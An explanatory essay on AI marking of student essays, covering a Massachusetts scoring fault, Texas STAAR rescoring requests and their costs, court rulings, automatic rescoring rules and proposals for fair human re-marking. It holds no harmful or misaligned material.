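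The teacher told the principal and district leaders, and the district alerted the state. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state had resolved the fault by early August, before families normally receive the full score reports. Massachusetts sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems, and the fault was caught in this period. But the scores would have stood if nobody had objected, and most teachers had little chance of spotting a pattern because the 1,400 essays were spread across 145 districts, or about ten in each.

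People also score 10% of the state's essays as a check. A random sample of that size, 75,000 essays, would have included about 140 of the wrong scores. That is fewer than one in 500, so they would hardly have changed the average agreement between the engine and people. A 0 beside a human 6 should still have stood out. Perhaps the check came before the fault, or nobody followed up individual disagreements. To catch this kind of fault with a sample, a state has to investigate every large gap between the engine's score and the human one, as well as calculate the average.

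Scoring errors on this scale happened before AI grading. Bowman (2000), in *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes*, reports that a contractor gave wrong scores to more than 47,000 Minnesota students on a mathematics test. The contractor told 7,930 of them that they had failed when they had passed, and 54 seniors were wrongly denied diplomas. A later correction does little for a student who should already have graduated.

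### What happened when Texas districts asked for a human score

Texas districts can ask for a person to rescore a written answer. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives the results for that year:

| Requests | Tests submitted | Share that went up |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 5,420 | 35% |
| Alpine, a small rural district | 79 | about 37% |
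| Whole state, by late July | about 21,600 | 28% |

At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 scores rose and seven students went from failing their English test to passing it. One could stay in a class period with the basketball team, and others avoided remedial English.

These figures exaggerate how often the engine is wrong. Districts choose the tests they think will go up. Texas also never lowers a score on review, so the results omit cases where the reviewer would have given a lower score. Suppose two equally good human markers give the same score to 60% of essays, and the second is higher on 20% and lower on 20%. If the second marker rescored a random batch under the Texas rule, 20% of the scores would go up. When districts choose the essays, 28% or 35% is not surprising.

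Five districts sued over Texas's school ratings, arguing in part that machine scoring made the tests unreliable. The court dismissed the case in July 2025. It reasoned that rescoring can show whether a machine and a person agree, but not necessarily which of them was right. The judges relied on the state's experts because the districts had called none, and did not test the scoring engine themselves. They also noted that Texas law doesn't specify whether people or machines should grade the tests.

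The third-grade results are much harder to explain by ordinary disagreement between markers. Of the roughly 450 tests Dallas submitted, about 85% received a higher score, and nearly 40% gained four points or more on a ten-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted received a higher score. This may be because districts submitted many essays that had been given automatic zeros, but that is a guess. The state told Alpine's superintendent that scores vary for both human and machine markers, which is true but doesn't explain why third grade was so different.

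### Who appeals

Only about 0.7% of Texas's reading tests had gone for rescoring by late July 2025. According to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*, the district, not the student, files the request with a purchase order number, and pays $50 if the score doesn't improve.

At that price, Dallas's 5,420 requests would have cost about $176,000, or $93 for each score that rose. A large district can afford to risk that much, but the principal of the Dallas high school doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 for a second opinion. If each family had to decide whether to take that risk, students from richer homes would probably get more of their scoring errors corrected.

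Time is another barrier. For the December 2025 tests, districts had from 15 to 29 January to submit requests that would count towards school ratings. Even requests submitted on time can be processed too late to affect those ratings. Arlington, near Dallas, submitted 4,370 requests, but the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that the 2025 ratings didn't reflect them when they came out. The Dallas Express says the district paid more than $200,000 and blamed the delay on an error on the receiving side. In December, 38 of its schools received higher scores.

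Asking is easier in a university course, but students may still stay silent. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes a course of 24 students in which nobody asked for a regrade on any of four AI-assisted assessments, although on one of them the system's marks differed from the teaching staff's by an average of about four points out of 100. Students may have thought the marks close enough. The seven who answered a survey said they were fairly comfortable asking for a regrade and slightly preferred AI-assisted marking to manual marking. We don't know what the other 17 thought, and the absence of appeals is not evidence that the marks were right.

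Students also need to know roughly how often a machine is wrong to decide whether to appeal. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes an experiment with a GPT-4 grader for computer science answers. One group of students saw the grader's accuracy scores, measured on real student work. A university could publish such scores before results day, ideally for each question.

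### Errors that nobody reports

AI tends to mark weak essays generously, so the students who write them are the most likely to pass when they should have failed. Appeals are least useful for these students, who have little reason to challenge a generous mark.

Letting marks fall on appeal would correct some of these errors, but it would also deter students from appealing. A student who scored 41 when the pass mark is 40 would be foolish to risk it. Texas's rule that scores can only rise makes appealing safer but pushes scores up overall. Even one inflated score can do harm. A third-grader whose reading score is too high may miss out on extra help, and a nursing student who passes undeservedly could harm a patient.

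The best compromise is probably to keep appeals risk-free and check a separate random sample for generous marks. If the sample shows that the machine systematically passes weak work, people can re-mark the whole group before the school releases any results. After release, it would be hard to justify lowering only the sampled marks.

Texas now reviews some scores without waiting for a complaint. The Texas Education Agency (2026) says it has automatically rescored essays since the December 2025 tests when a student is within one point of the next performance level. The agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says a new law requires this, free of charge, from 2027–28. A separate agency notice says the rescoring is done by hand.

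This is fairer than a system that depends on which district can spare $50, but it covers only students just below a boundary, not those just above it. If a second marker would raise 20% of the marks in the first group and lower 20% in the second, Texas will correct only the mistakes that hurt students. A university could instead send every mark within a few points of the pass mark, above or below, to a lecturer before results come out.

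A review by the institution can also reach many more students. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (September 2026) reported that an annual check by content experts had given extra credit to about 27,200 students. That is more than four times the number of scores that the 2025 requests had changed by late July. The experts were checking short typed responses that had been scored with an answer key rather than by the engine. Answer-key scoring also needs human review because the original rules can miss answers that deserve credit, such as "ferst" for "first".

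### Appeals or prior review?

In the earlier example, an AI marked 30 of 200 scripts wrongly. The table compares ways of dealing with those errors, again with invented inputs. Half of the wrong grades are too low. The ten appeals come from a third of the students marked too low and a few who were marked correctly. Reviewers correct four in five of the wrong grades they see on appeal and leave the correct ones unchanged. A person marking from scratch gets 10% of scripts wrong and takes 15 minutes per script, while checking an AI mark takes ten minutes.

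| Procedure | Wrong grades left | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks all 200 and catches 40% of the errors | 21.4 | 33 |
| Machine marks stand unless students appeal | 26 | 2.5 |
| People mark 56 scripts, which include half the errors | 20.6 | 14 |
| The same, with appeals on the other scripts | 18.6 | 16.5 |

Appeals alone remove four errors. Even if every student marked too low appealed and won, the 15 grades that are too high would remain. On these numbers, having people mark 28% of the scripts without seeing the AI's marks would leave slightly fewer errors than requiring a person to confirm every mark. It would also take less than half the time, saving 19 hours.

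The result depends on how well the software's confidence scores predict its errors. If they didn't predict them at all, the 56 scripts sent to people would contain only about eight of the 30 errors, and about 27 wrong grades would remain. To match full checking, those scripts must contain nearly half of the errors. People may also make more mistakes on these scripts, which tend to be the hard ones.

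Texas can test its confidence scores because it has hundreds of thousands of human marks, but a lecturer with 150 essays and a new question can't do the same. Routing is therefore much better suited to a state exam, or to a question that thousands of students answer every year, than to a seminar essay.

Someone also has to maintain the checks. The Texas agency told The Austin Chronicle that if the engine stops matching human scores well enough, it pauses scoring, retrains the engine and rescores the affected answers. David DeMatthews of the University of Texas at Austin worries more about what happens later, telling the newspaper that "people stop checking."

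### What a right to a human re-mark should include

A promise of human review can mean very different things.

| Rule | Who has to act | Cost to the student's side | Who it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas rescoring request | The district | $50 if the score doesn't rise | Students whose district doesn't ask |
| Texas automatic rescoring | The state | None | Anyone further from a boundary, or marked too high |
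| Texas bill of 2025, as introduced | A parent of a student who failed | None | Students who passed but deserved a higher level |
| University of Utah guidelines | The instructor, before the grade is final | None | Students whose errors the instructor overlooks |

The bill, on the Texas Legislature's website, would have required the state to tell parents of their right to a rescore by traditional methods, without machine grading. This is clearer than most appeal rules. Utah's approach gives every student a review without a request, but doesn't require the reviewer to mark the work afresh. The UK's data-protection safeguards let a student obtain human intervention in an automated grade, but don't set out how to re-mark an essay.

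A university that allowed automatic marks would need more specific rules for appeals. The reviewer should read the whole piece of work without seeing the machine's mark or comments, have the power to change the result, and explain the new mark using the rubric. The review should be free, and the university should finish it before the exam board meets or the student has to enrol in a remedial course. If an appeal succeeds, other students affected by the same problem should benefit too.

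### Is a student owed a person's judgement?

Some people think a machine shouldn't decide the final mark even if it is as accurate as a person. In *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, Kang argues that Massachusetts disrespects students by asking them to use their brains and then having people look at only 10% of their work. Kang says that nobody would accept a student handing in an essay written by ChatGPT, so the state shouldn't use a model to read students' essays.

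The comparison with cheating is weaker than it looks because writing an essay and scoring it have different purposes. A student writes to learn, or to show what they have learned, and using ChatGPT defeats that purpose. A state scores the essay to measure it, which a machine might do well. A temporary scorer marking hundreds of anonymous scripts has little relationship with the students either. If the machine is more consistent, using it could be more respectful, because a student's result would depend less on who marked the script.

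Kang's objection is stronger for coursework, where a student expects a particular teacher to read the essay, as Swanson's student did. But a teacher could read and discuss the essay while a machine set the mark. So the objection more directly supports a duty to read students' work than a ban on machine marks.

Automated scoring predicts what human markers would have given, based on what they gave before, so it has no precedent for an essay that is good in a way the earlier essays were not. A former Texas scorer told The Austin Chronicle that such a machine might give a student with an unusually flowery style a lower mark than they deserve. A person can recognise that the rubric didn't anticipate something and change their mind about what counts as good.

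Defenders of automated scoring can fairly reply that Texas sends unusual answers to people for this reason, and that tired human scorers miss originality too. But Texas's filter catches unfamiliar words and odd patterns of scores, so it can miss an original argument written in ordinary words. The case for a person is strongest where the mark is meant partly to reward originality, as in a final-year dissertation, and weakest for a two-point reading question with a clear answer.
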